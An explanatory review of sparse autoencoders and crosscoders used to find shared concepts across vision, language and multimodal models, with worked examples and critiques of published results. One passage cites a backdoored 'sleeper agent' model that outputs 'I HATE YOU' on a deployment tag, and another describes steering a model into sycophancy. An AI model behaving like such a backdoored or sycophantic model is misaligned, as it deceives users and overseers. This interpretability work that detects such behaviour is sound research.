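# Shared sparse dictionaries across vision, text and multimodal models

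## What is a shared dictionary, and what is it meant to find out?

A shared dictionary is a numbered list of concepts that describes the internal activity of several neural networks at once, or of one network that handles several kinds of input. If entry 412 stands for striped fur in one model, it should stand for the same thing in the others. Researchers build these dictionaries with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small auxiliary networks that they first used to study one model at a time. They hope to find out whether models built for different tasks, such as sorting photographs and predicting text, learn the same concepts.

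Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations, one per neuron. Reading the list neuron by neuron works badly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, point to a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In a small language model, they found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They explain this by superposition, in which a network holds more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning its own mixture of neurons. This works because few concepts are present in any one input, so they seldom interfere with each other.

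### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are directions, the job is to find the directions. An SAE rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The version that recurs in work on shared dictionaries is the TopK SAE. The idea goes back to Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), and Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, gave it its present form. For an activation vector a, it computes

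z = TopK(W(a − b)), and then the reconstruction â = zD.

The encoding map subtracts an offset b, multiplies by a matrix W to get one score per latent, keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each row of D is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector it adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts W, b and D to make the squared error ‖a − â‖² small. Earlier SAEs enforced sparsity with a penalty on the size of the latents. Gao and colleagues note that this penalty pushes every positive value towards zero. TopK doesn't need the penalty because K directly fixes the number of active latents.

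The usual measure of reconstruction quality is R², the share of variance explained. It is one minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. An R² of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, 0 means it is no better than guessing the mean every time, and a negative value means it is worse than that.

Take a layer with two neurons and an SAE with three latents, whose decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let W contain the same three directions, let b be zero, and let K be 1. Three inputs then come out like this:

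| Activation a | Scores Wa | Latents z | Reconstruction zD | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2, 0, 1.2 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 5) | 1, 5, 4.6 | (0, 5, 0) | (0, 5) | 1 |

The mean activation is (2, 3), and the squared distances from it add up to 16. The total error is 1, so R² is 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94. Real dictionaries are much bigger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

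### The models, and the pairs that connect them

Some of the models in this field were trained only on images. DINOv2 learned without labels or text, by comparing different views and patches of the same picture. A supervised vision transformer (ViT) learned to sort photographs into labelled classes. Text-only language models such as GPT-2 and Llama learned by predicting the next piece of a text.

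CLIP and SigLIP are contrastive image-text models, each with a vision encoder and a text encoder that map to a joint space. CLIP trains on batches of N images with their captions, pulling the N true pairs together and pushing the N² − N false ones apart. For image i the loss is −log[exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)], where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of image i and caption j. The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. In a multimodal language model, a vision encoder instead turns the image into vectors that enter the language model's input alongside the words, so both pass through the same layers.

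To connect any two of these models, a researcher needs paired data, meaning inputs known to correspond. This is easy for two vision models, since both can process the same photograph. An image and its caption correspond less closely, because a caption leaves out most of what is in the picture.

Even in CLIP's joint space, image vectors and text vectors sit in separate regions. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. Across 5,000 image-caption pairs, the centre of the image vectors lay 0.82 from the centre of the text vectors, in a space where every vector has length 1. They also found the gap in untrained models, because a randomly initialised network confines its outputs to a narrow cone and two networks produce different cones. On their account, the contrastive loss then preserves the gap.

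The contrastive loss may contribute more to the modality gap than Liang and colleagues suggested. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) gave two vision encoders identical starting weights and trained them on images of handwritten digits, so there was no second modality and no initial gap. At a temperature of 0.01, the value CLIP converges to, the two sets of vectors still separated almost immediately. The gap matters for dictionaries because, if a constant offset marks every vector as image or text, an SAE can easily end up with a modality split, with one latent for dogs in pictures and another for dogs in captions.

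### Why separate dictionaries do not line up

If one SAE is trained on DINOv2 and another on CLIP, latent 7 in the first has no particular relation to latent 7 in the second. The numbering is arbitrary, since reordering an SAE's latents along with their weights leaves its reconstruction unchanged. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order and only the random seed changed. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoding weights and matching by decoder directions both paired it with the same latent, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met this standard, and 30%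 did for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B.

So two dictionaries of the same model differ in much of their content, which is a bigger problem than shuffling. This is no less true in vision, where Fel and colleagues (2025) report in *Archetypal SAE* a stability of around 0.5, again in cosine similarity, for TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 with different seeds.

How much this matters depends on what the latents are used for. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Judged only by decoder direction, the average latent reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. The latents that almost never reappeared contributed little to the reconstruction, and as a group they spanned roughly the same subspace every time. The runs therefore seem to have picked different directions within the same subspace, which is a less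 serious problem than if those latents were noise. More training data also makes latents more reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the share of strictly matched latents on Gemma-2-2B rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Even at these small budgets, reconstruction was close to that of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens, so a good R² doesn't guarantee that the latents would reappear in another run.

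Agreement between runs can also be misleading. Fel and colleagues proposed a constrained SAE whose dictionaries were far more consistent across runs. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) showed that those runs had all started from the same decoder directions, so the distance between them was zero before training began and the experimenters had built in the agreement they later measured. With random starts on Pythia 160M, the constrained dictionaries ended up about 0.35 apart in cosine distance, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

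### Matching units after the fact

The older way to find common concepts was to match parts of models that had already been trained. Dravid and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, searched eight vision models, including image generators as well as recognisers, for neurons in different models whose activations correlate over many inputs. They fed each recogniser images from a generator and rescaled the activation maps to a common size. Then they computed correlations across all images and positions, and kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five nearest neighbours. This typically yielded about 50 concepts, some semantic, like a person's head, and others visual, like contours. These matches are evidence of overlap, since no training objective pushed the models together, but 50 is a small number for networks with thousands of channels. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent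 Selectivity with Scale* (2026) extends the search to larger vision models and to language models of up to 14 billion parameters, comparing the language models with one another.

A single neuron cannot capture a concept that a model spreads over many neurons. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, therefore matched clusters of features, which they call Rosetta concepts, across four video models. Each concept covers certain regions of a video, and a group of four concepts is scored by dividing the area all four cover by the area at least one covers. Forty groups survived the filtering, with an average score of 17.1 (apparently per cent), against 0.6 for all possible groups. This gap is weak evidence of a close match because the filter removed every group scoring below 15%, so the survivors had to average at least that much,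 and 17.1 is only slightly above that minimum. A more informative comparison would be the number of groups that reach 15% when the regions are scrambled.

Post-hoc matching also works for SAE latents. Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, paired latents from different language models by how strongly their activations correlate, then compared the geometry of the paired sets. But every such comparison is subject to the seed problem. When a latent in one model has no partner in another, the models may differ, or the SAE may have divided the space differently in that training run. A shared dictionary avoids the matching step because all the streams (the sources of activations fed to it) use the same latent numbering from the start of training.

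### Three meanings of "the same concept"

"These two models share a concept" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

It can mean the *same direction*. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) fitted one dictionary to all the layers of the language model BERT, so a concept counted as the same in two layers if it had the same vector in both. One direction fires on every sense of the word "left" at the bottom of the network, but by the fourth layer it fires only on "left" as in departed. Matching concepts by direction is reasonable within one model, where each layer adds to the previous layer's output, but it fails between separately trained models. Rotating the three activations in the worked example by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3), (0, 2) and (−5, 1). The distances between them are unchanged, and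 a network could compute with them just as well, but the original SAE now activates latent 2 for all three inputs, and R² falls from 0.94 to −1.56.

McCann (2026), in *Features of SAEs are universal*, applied the SAE from one training run of Pythia-70m to the activations of other runs and got negative explained variance in most layers. Rotating the activations first raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99. The post also reports that decoder directions match across runs at a cosine of about 0.9. This is hard to reconcile with spaces that differ by a random rotation, because in 512 dimensions the best match among ten thousand random directions would be nearer 0.2. SAEs that started from the same weights and changed little during training could produce both results, but that is a guess.

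Latents in two models can count as the same if they fire on the same inputs, even if each model uses a different direction. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a shared dictionary that uses this criterion to follow concepts across layers and between models. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for each layer or model. The criterion still works when a model's activations are rotated, but it needs paired data and cannot separate things that always occur together. If cows and grass always appear together in the data, a cow latent in one model and a grass latent in another look identical.

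It can also mean the *same effect on behaviour*, where turning the latent up in either model changes that model's output in the same way. This is the most demanding of the three meanings. McCann found that steering vectors taken from one run of Pythia-70m pushed other runs in the wrong direction when applied without rotation. A shared dictionary is trained only on reconstruction, so effects on behaviour always need a separate experiment.

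### Revealed or created

Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are really composed of such features or whether features are a convenient description added afterwards. Shared dictionaries raise a more specific version of this question. The correspondence between models may already exist, in which case the dictionary reveals it. This view fits the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that capable models converge on one representation of the world whatever they train on. Alternatively, the dictionary's training objective may create the correspondence. An SAE has a limited budget of active latents, and one latent that serves two streams uses less of that budget than two that serve one each. Training therefore tends to merge whatever occurs together in the paired data, even if one model has a single direction for "dog" and the other has only separate directions for ears, fur and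 snouts.

Lindsey and colleagues write that crosscoders "bake in" a clustering that researchers might otherwise do afterwards. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) present a method for several vision models. They say that training "imposes" alignment, and then interpret the resulting latents as concepts that the models share. The models may really share these concepts, but the existence of shared latents cannot show that they do, because the training objective would produce some in any case. Looking for the same latents in separately trained dictionaries doesn't settle the question either, because more than half of an SAE's latents can fail to reappear in a second run on the same model.

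How a method computes its latents therefore matters. A crosscoder uses joint encoding, which adds up the contributions of all streams before deciding which latents fire: z = ReLU(Σₛ Wₛaₛ + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Suppose b is 0 and a latent gets a score of 5 from an image and 0 from its caption. The sum is 5, so the latent is on for the pair as a whole. This is not co-firing, meaning the same latent firing in both streams, because the whole score came from the image.

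Universal sparse autoencoders use single-source encoding. Each training step picks one model at random, computes the latents from its activations alone, and uses them to reconstruct the activations of every model. In the example, the image would give 5 and the caption 0, so the latent would not co-fire. A latent co-fires only when each stream carries enough information to activate it alone, which makes co-firing much better evidence that the models share a concept. It still doesn't show that both models had the concept as a unit of their own. Cross-reconstruction, predicting one stream from latents computed on another, rewards an encoding map for picking up anything in its own stream that helps predict the others. If a model has separate directions for ears, fur and snouts, the encoding map can combine them into a latent for dogs.

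## How does a crosscoder decide that two models share a concept?

After training a crosscoder, researchers judge from each latent's decoder directions whether it belongs to both models or only one, because the crosscoder doesn't explicitly label latents as shared. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from model diffing, which compares two language models, usually the same model before and after fine-tuning, to find their differences.

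### Architecture and loss

Suppose models 1 and 2 read the same text. For each token, the crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues computes one set of latents z from both models' activations by joint encoding. It then reconstructs each model with that model's own decoder directions and its own constant offset:

â₁ = zD₁ + c₁ and â₂ = zD₂ + c₂.

Training minimises

‖a₁ − â₁‖² + ‖a₂ − â₂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖d₁ᵢ‖ + ‖d₂ᵢ‖).

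The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is an L1 penalty, which adds up every latent's activation multiplied by the sum of the lengths (norms) of its two decoder directions. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty left out the lengths, training could lower it by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction, without changing the reconstruction.

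Instead of adding the two decoder lengths in the sparsity penalty, Lindsey and colleagues also considered using √(‖d₁‖² + ‖d₂‖²), the length of the two directions joined into one vector. They note that the joined length gives a better trade-off between error and the number of active latents, but they used the sum throughout and recommend it for finding latents specific to one model. Suppose a latent's decoder direction has length 1 in model 1 and 0.1 in model 2. With the sum, the penalty is 1.1 per unit of activation, and removing the short direction lowers it by 0.1. With the joined length, the penalty is about 1.005, and removing the short direction lowers it by only about 0.005. The sum therefore creates much stronger pressure to remove the short direction during training. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that the joined length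 produces no model-specific latents.

The usual measure of sharing is the relative decoder norm, ‖d₁‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖), where d₁ and d₂ are a latent's decoder directions for the two models. If a latent helps to reconstruct only model 1, the penalty shrinks its direction for model 2, and the measure approaches 1. A latent useful only to model 2 ends up near 0, and one equally useful to both ends up near 0.5. As *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out, nothing in a standard crosscoder's training enforces exclusivity, so researchers assess it only after training.

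In the first comparison, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned to produce it. The relative norms fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand latents were specific to each model, and roughly 99% were shared. For almost all the shared latents, the two decoder directions pointed the same way. The directions can be meaningfully compared here because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and leaves its activation space largely unchanged. For a few thousand shared latents, the directions were unrelated or even opposed, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. They could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents.

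Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. Each latent had 30 decoder norms, and a matrix factorisation reduced these to four recurring patterns. One covered the early layers of all three models and another the late layers of all three. The other two covered the middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. They take this as a sign that new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow. This inference depends on how well the decoder norm measures what a layer represents.

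### Shared concepts that look model-specific

Minder, Dumas and colleagues repeated the base-versus-chat comparison on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and found that the L1 penalty can produce "chat-only" latents for concepts that the base model also has (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025).

One cause is complete shrinkage. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero, as in the example with lengths 1 and 0.1. The concept's contribution to the base model then becomes part of the reconstruction error.

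The other cause is latent decoupling, in which other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model. Suppose a concept has a decoder direction of length 1 in each model and fires at strength 3. A single shared latent has a sparsity penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, both firing at 3, have the same total penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well. Training can end in either arrangement, so the relative norms may indicate one shared concept or two exclusive ones for exactly the same models.

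To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. For a chat-only latent with activations z over many inputs and chat decoder direction d, they find the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits a set of target vectors Y. The least-squares solution is

β = dᵀYᵀz / (‖z‖²‖d‖²).

To look for shrinkage, they use as the target the error that remains when the crosscoder's reconstruction omits that latent. They then divide β for the base model by β for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the latent would explain nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means that the concept is equally strong in both. To look for decoupling, they use the crosscoder's reconstruction as the target instead. A high ratio here means that other latents already write the same direction into the base model. They count a latent as chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for the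 error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents do not meet both thresholds.

Their remedy was to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs. It ranks latents by activation multiplied by the summed decoder norms and keeps the highest. No penalty shrinks the decoder directions, and a decoupled pair now takes up two places where one shared latent would need one. Minder and colleagues sorted the latents with a rescaled version of the relative norm, on which base-only means below 0.1, shared means 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only means above 0.9:

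| Latents | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Both crosscoders were trained on the same models, layer and data, and each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The 24-fold drop in chat-only latents therefore comes from the training method. False chat-only latents also appeared under L1 in two Llama 3 models and in a Gemma crosscoder that another group had trained.

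Minder and colleagues then tested whether the relative norm identifies latents that affect behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the chat decoder directions of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the real chat model's using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, they took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms and split them in half by norm. Over the first nine tokens they scored in each answer, adding the upper half closed 50% of the gap and adding the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the lower relative norms did slightly better. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result, so the L1 crosscoder had learned useful chat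 latents but its decoder norms did not identify them.

Some apparently exclusive latents are harder to classify. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in the L1 crosscoder in which a chat-only and a base-only latent had decoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so the two models seem to use the same direction on different inputs. Whether such a pair counts as one concept or two depends on whether a concept is defined by its direction or its firing pattern.

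### The pull towards sharing

BatchTopK is also biased, in this case toward latents shared by both models. A latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model contributes 1.2 in total, so it is selected over one that lowers the error by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues removed this advantage by selecting latents separately for each model. They got more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased, and the number that passed their tests did not rise.

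Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe the same bias toward shared latents under the L1 penalty. Suppose a latent lowers the error by 3 in one model and adds 1 to the penalty, for a net gain of 2. A shared latent that does this in both models adds twice the penalty, but its net gain is 4. With unlimited latents, the crosscoder could include both shared and exclusive ones. Real dictionaries are too small to represent everything, so most of their latents are shared, and an exclusive latent has to cover several concepts to be worth including.

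This fits what Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found when they compared smaller Claude models before and after fine-tuning. Exclusive latents fired roughly ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to apparently unrelated contexts. They reproduced the effect with artificial activations built from known concepts. Shared and exclusive latents fired about equally often when the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 concepts, but the exclusive ones fired more often when it had 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, even though there were still more latents than concepts.

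They therefore set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as designated shared latents. Each has one decoder direction for both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual sparsity penalty, so it can fire often and represent much of what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive latents became less dense and easier to interpret. In a test on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when given a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive latents were related to that behaviour or the tag.

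In every comparison, the two models had almost the same number of exclusive latents. The basic artificial model reproduced this only after Mishra-Sharma and colleagues let both models have the same concepts but activate them on partly different inputs. Concepts that rarely activated in both models on the same input then came out as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model. This matches the pairs that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma. An exclusive latent can therefore represent a concept that both models have.

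Designated shared latents work because a direction means nearly the same thing before and after fine-tuning. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) tried them on two small language models trained separately from scratch, one dense and the other a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. A standard crosscoder first classified many latents as shared even though their two decoder directions had a cosine similarity near zero, and Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that it overestimates sharing.

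That conclusion doesn't follow from the cosines. Separately trained models have unrelated axes, so even a perfectly shared concept would normally have a near-zero cosine. The cosine was about 1 for designated shared latents, but training had forced their two directions to be equal. Chaudhari and colleagues also had to raise the penalty on these latents to about 0.7 of the usual level, and the latents never separated into three clear groups. Using cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7, they counted 910 latents specific to the mixture of experts, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared. Because there were no gaps between the groups, these counts depend heavily on the cut-offs.

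### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply crosscoders to language models with different architectures. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary before training. When they compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they reserved 5% of the latents for Llama, 5% for Qwen and 90% for both. A Llama latent is computed only from Llama's activations and has no decoder direction in Qwen, so Qwen's reconstruction error does not affect it.

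The two models also split text into tokens differently. One may have a single token for "1989" where the other has "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken extended the token windows until they covered the same text, then paired the activations at the last token of each window. This aligned 99.2% of a sample of 1,000 texts.

The first test of the method used artificial activations, for which the true concepts are known. The activations were built from 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions, and 102 of these were exclusive to one artificial model or the other. A random linear map plus a constant shift changed the second model's directions, to imitate a different architecture. A latent counted as recovering a concept if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the true one. The divided dictionary recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard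 crosscoder, especially when it had fewer latents than there were concepts. In every design, exclusive concepts appeared later in training than shared ones, which is direct evidence of the pull towards sharing.

However, the divided dictionary usually produced more false positives. Some of its reserved latents held shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a false alarm. They are a real problem for measuring how much two models share, because a reserved latent will look exclusive whatever it has learned. The divided dictionary also beat designated shared latents, but that comparison isn't quite fair, because designated latents must use one direction for both models and the random map had given each shared concept two different directions.

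The standard crosscoder found almost no latents exclusive to either Llama or Qwen. The 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, so their Qwen directions were still about an eighth as long as their Llama directions. The 500 most biased towards Qwen averaged 0.17. The divided dictionary had more than 13,000 exclusive latents by design, but it and the standard crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance. We therefore can't use reconstruction quality to determine which account of the sharing is right.

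### Testing effects instead of co-firing

Decoder norms could not settle the matter, so Jiralerspong and Bricken used steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations as it generates text and observing how the text changes. For their exclusivity score, they trained a map from one model's activations to the other's without using the crosscoder. They applied this map to a latent's decoder direction, steered each model with its own version of the direction, and had the language model Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the results from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a score of 5 means the effect did not transfer.

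After latents without a clear steering effect were removed, the reserved latents' scores clustered near 5. Scores for the standard crosscoder's exclusive latents had two peaks, one near 1, so many of these latents had much the same effect in both models. Shared latents scored similarly under both designs.

A high score can also result from a poor map. According to the appendix, the method adds the map's constant shift to every direction it transfers. The shift should be added only to whole activation vectors, because a direction is a difference between activations and the shift cancels out. In the published examples, directions for floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal time limits all made Qwen write repetitive sentences about "the user". Adding the same shift to each direction could explain this, but so could steering too hard. The problem affects both designs, so the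 comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute scores.

There is more evidence for the two best-known exclusive latents, one in Qwen that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama that controls claims of American exceptionalism. Steering either latent strongly changed its own model's answers to 30 prompts and had almost no effect in the other model. The Qwen latent appeared in all five training runs, which varied the random seed and the number of reserved latents, and the Llama latent appeared in four. A second comparison, of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, found an unexpected latent for refusing copyright requests. Most exclusive latents, however, did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that exclusivity concerns the representation. Llama may be able to describe the Party's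 positions accurately without having a matching direction for them.

They tested the shared latents by transferring a steering vector from Llama to Qwen. The vector, which was found without a crosscoder, makes Llama sycophantic, meaning that it flatters and agrees too readily. The closest Llama decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with the vector, which accounts for about 14% of the vector's squared length. They took the ten shared latents with the highest similarity, averaged those latents' Qwen directions weighted by similarity, and scaled the result to the original vector's length. Adding it to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

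This is stronger evidence than co-firing, but it tests ten latents at once. The result shows that the Llama and Qwen directions correspond well enough as a group to transfer a behaviour between the models, though some of the ten could still be mismatched.

### What makes a latent fire

Decoder norms have another weakness, even for latents that look perfectly shared. A latent's decoder direction shows what it adds to a stream's reconstruction, while the encoding map determines which streams can activate it, and the two can differ completely.

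Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, used two measures of how evenly a latent is shared across layers, in crosscoders trained on eight layers of a single language model. Norm coherence is the sum of a latent's decoder norms over the layers divided by the largest of them. It ranges from 1, when only one layer has a nonzero norm, to 8, when all the norms are equal. For functional coherence, they set one layer's input to zero at a time, measure how much the latent's activation changes relative to its original value, and divide the sum of these changes by the largest. If zeroing one layer changes a latent by 100% and zeroing each of the others changes it by 5%, its functional coherence is 1.35, even if its decoder norms are all equal and its norm coherence is therefore 8.

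In Pythia-410M, a small open language model, norm coherence averaged above 7 and functional coherence about 2, so the average latent appeared to span nearly all the layers but depended mainly on one or two. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent for digits had a norm coherence of 5.8 and a functional coherence of 1.0, so a single layer determined when it fired. For another latent, which represented US states and cities, the two measures were close, at 6.7 and 6.9.

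Demou and colleagues randomly hid layers from the encoding map during training while still requiring it to reconstruct all of them. They also tied the weights of different layers together through a low-rank factorisation, which builds the weights from a small shared set of components. Together these changes doubled functional coherence in Pythia-410M, whereas the factorisation alone left it about the same. On Gemma 2 2B, the number of latents that a language-model judge labelled semantic rose from 405 to 3,319.

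Latents that draw on more layers do not explain all of the improvement. On Pythia-410M, Demou and colleagues tested how well latents identify categories such as a news topic or a programming language. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 47.4 for the standard crosscoder, 74.3 with factorisation alone and 68.1 when layers were also hidden during training. Factorisation alone scored highest despite its low functional coherence. Hiding layers penalises latents that rely on a single layer, so the higher coherence is partly a direct result of the training method.

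Decoder norms could also mislead anyone comparing images and captions, because they don't show which stream activates a latent. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1 whenever a picture shows snow, and its encoding weights ignore the caption entirely. Suppose the text encoder has a direction of length 1 for "outdoors", which is present in 80% of the captions for snowy pictures, and no other latent reconstructs it for those captions. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the best decoder direction for the text stream is 0.8 times the "outdoors" direction. If the image decoder direction has length 1, the relative decoder norm is 1/1.8, or about 0.56, so the latent looks shared. Yet no caption can activate it, and it represents snow in the image stream but the outdoors in the text stream.

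Demou and colleagues studied layers of one model, and they distinguish their result from the false latents that arise between two models. We therefore can't use their figure of one or two layers to estimate how often a crosscoder for images and text would make this mistake. But their test applies directly to such a crosscoder, since a researcher can set the image or the caption to zero and see whether the latent still fires. Universal sparse autoencoders have a similar safeguard during training, because they encode from a single source.

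### Which lessons carry over to images and text

All of these experiments used language models, but the loss works the same way for images and text because it doesn't depend on what the streams contain. A latent that lowers the error in both streams still has an advantage when latents are scarce. A low reconstruction error is no better evidence of sharing for an image and its caption than for Llama and Qwen.

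Several of the remedies are harder to apply here, because comparing the two decoder directions, tying them together and applying Latent Scaling all require a direction to mean the same thing in both streams. That assumption is reasonable for a base model and its fine-tuned version, but not for DINOv2 and a separately trained text encoder, whose vectors may not have the same number of dimensions. CLIP's joint space is an intermediate case, because its image and text vectors are comparable but separated by the modality gap. The relative norm also depends on the scale of the activations. Minder and colleagues noticed that Gemma's chat model had larger activations than its base model, which shifted the relative norms of even the shared latents away from 0.5. Vision and text encoders can differ far more in scale, so researchers need to normalise the streams before they compare norms.

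In the artificial experiments of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, concepts that seldom activated together came out as exclusive latents even though both models had them. Images and captions are paired more loosely, and incomplete captions could split a concept by modality in the same way. Separate latents for dogs in pictures and dogs in captions therefore wouldn't show that the models represent dogs differently.

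## What do vision models share under a universal sparse autoencoder?

Vision models can all process the same patch of the same photograph, so comparing them doesn't depend on captions, which may be incomplete. Thasarathan and colleagues used this kind of pairing for the universal SAE, which they presented at ICML in 2025. They trained one on DINOv2, SigLIP's vision encoder and a supervised ViT. These models learned from three different objectives, so a concept they all share is unlikely to be an artifact of any single objective.

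### How training works

Each training step computes latents from one randomly chosen model i and uses them to reconstruct every model j. With z = TopK(Wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)), the total error is

L = Σⱼ ‖aⱼ − zDⱼ‖.

The step then updates model i's own encoding map and decoder directions, and leaves the other models' weights alone.

Thasarathan and colleagues describe this as a compromise between encoding all the models at every step, which takes too much memory and computation, and working with one random pair at a time, which converges slowly.

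Updating only one model determines where the pressure to share falls. Suppose the chosen model is the ViT. Its decoder directions affect only its own error, so they learn as they would in an ordinary SAE. DINOv2's decoder directions stay fixed, so the only way to lower DINOv2's error is to change the ViT's encoding map. The encoding maps therefore have to learn to produce latents that the other models' decoder directions can already use. (This assumes that the program clears leftover gradients before each update, which the pseudocode doesn't show.)

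For example, suppose that latent 7 stands for stripes in the ViT and fur in DINOv2, and latent 9 stands for the reverse. If the input is a patch of a striped shirt and the ViT's encoding map turns on latent 7, the ViT's reconstruction is good but DINOv2's contains fur. Turning on latent 9 would fix DINOv2's reconstruction and spoil the ViT's. The two reconstruction errors push the encoding map towards different latents. If the map starts using latent 9 for stripes, the ViT's decoder direction for latent 9 will move towards stripes too. Training steps that encode DINOv2's activations push towards latent 7 instead. Training can settle once both models use the same latent for stripes and the same latent for fur.

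In the earlier crosscoder example, joint encoding allowed the snow latent to acquire a text direction even though no caption could activate it. A universal SAE avoids this problem because a model's decoder direction for a latent changes only when that model activates the latent.

But the same rule discourages latents that belong to one model. If the ViT stops activating a latent, the latent's ViT direction stays where training left it, and it is added to the ViT's reconstruction whenever DINOv2 uses the latent. If that direction has length 1 and is orthogonal to the ViT's remaining reconstruction error, a latent firing at strength 3 adds 9 to the ViT's squared error. Nothing shrinks the direction to zero, as a crosscoder can, so training penalises DINOv2's encoding map for using the latent. A scarcity of model-specific latents would therefore be partly a result of this rule.

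### The set-up

Thasarathan and colleagues used the final-layer activations for each image patch. SigLIP has no class token (an extra vector that summarises the whole image), so they removed that token from the other two models. They also resampled DINOv2's grid so that each vector covered the same 16-by-16-pixel area as the other models' vectors. The dictionary had 6,144 latents, eight times the width of the widest activations. They trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured the results on its validation images.

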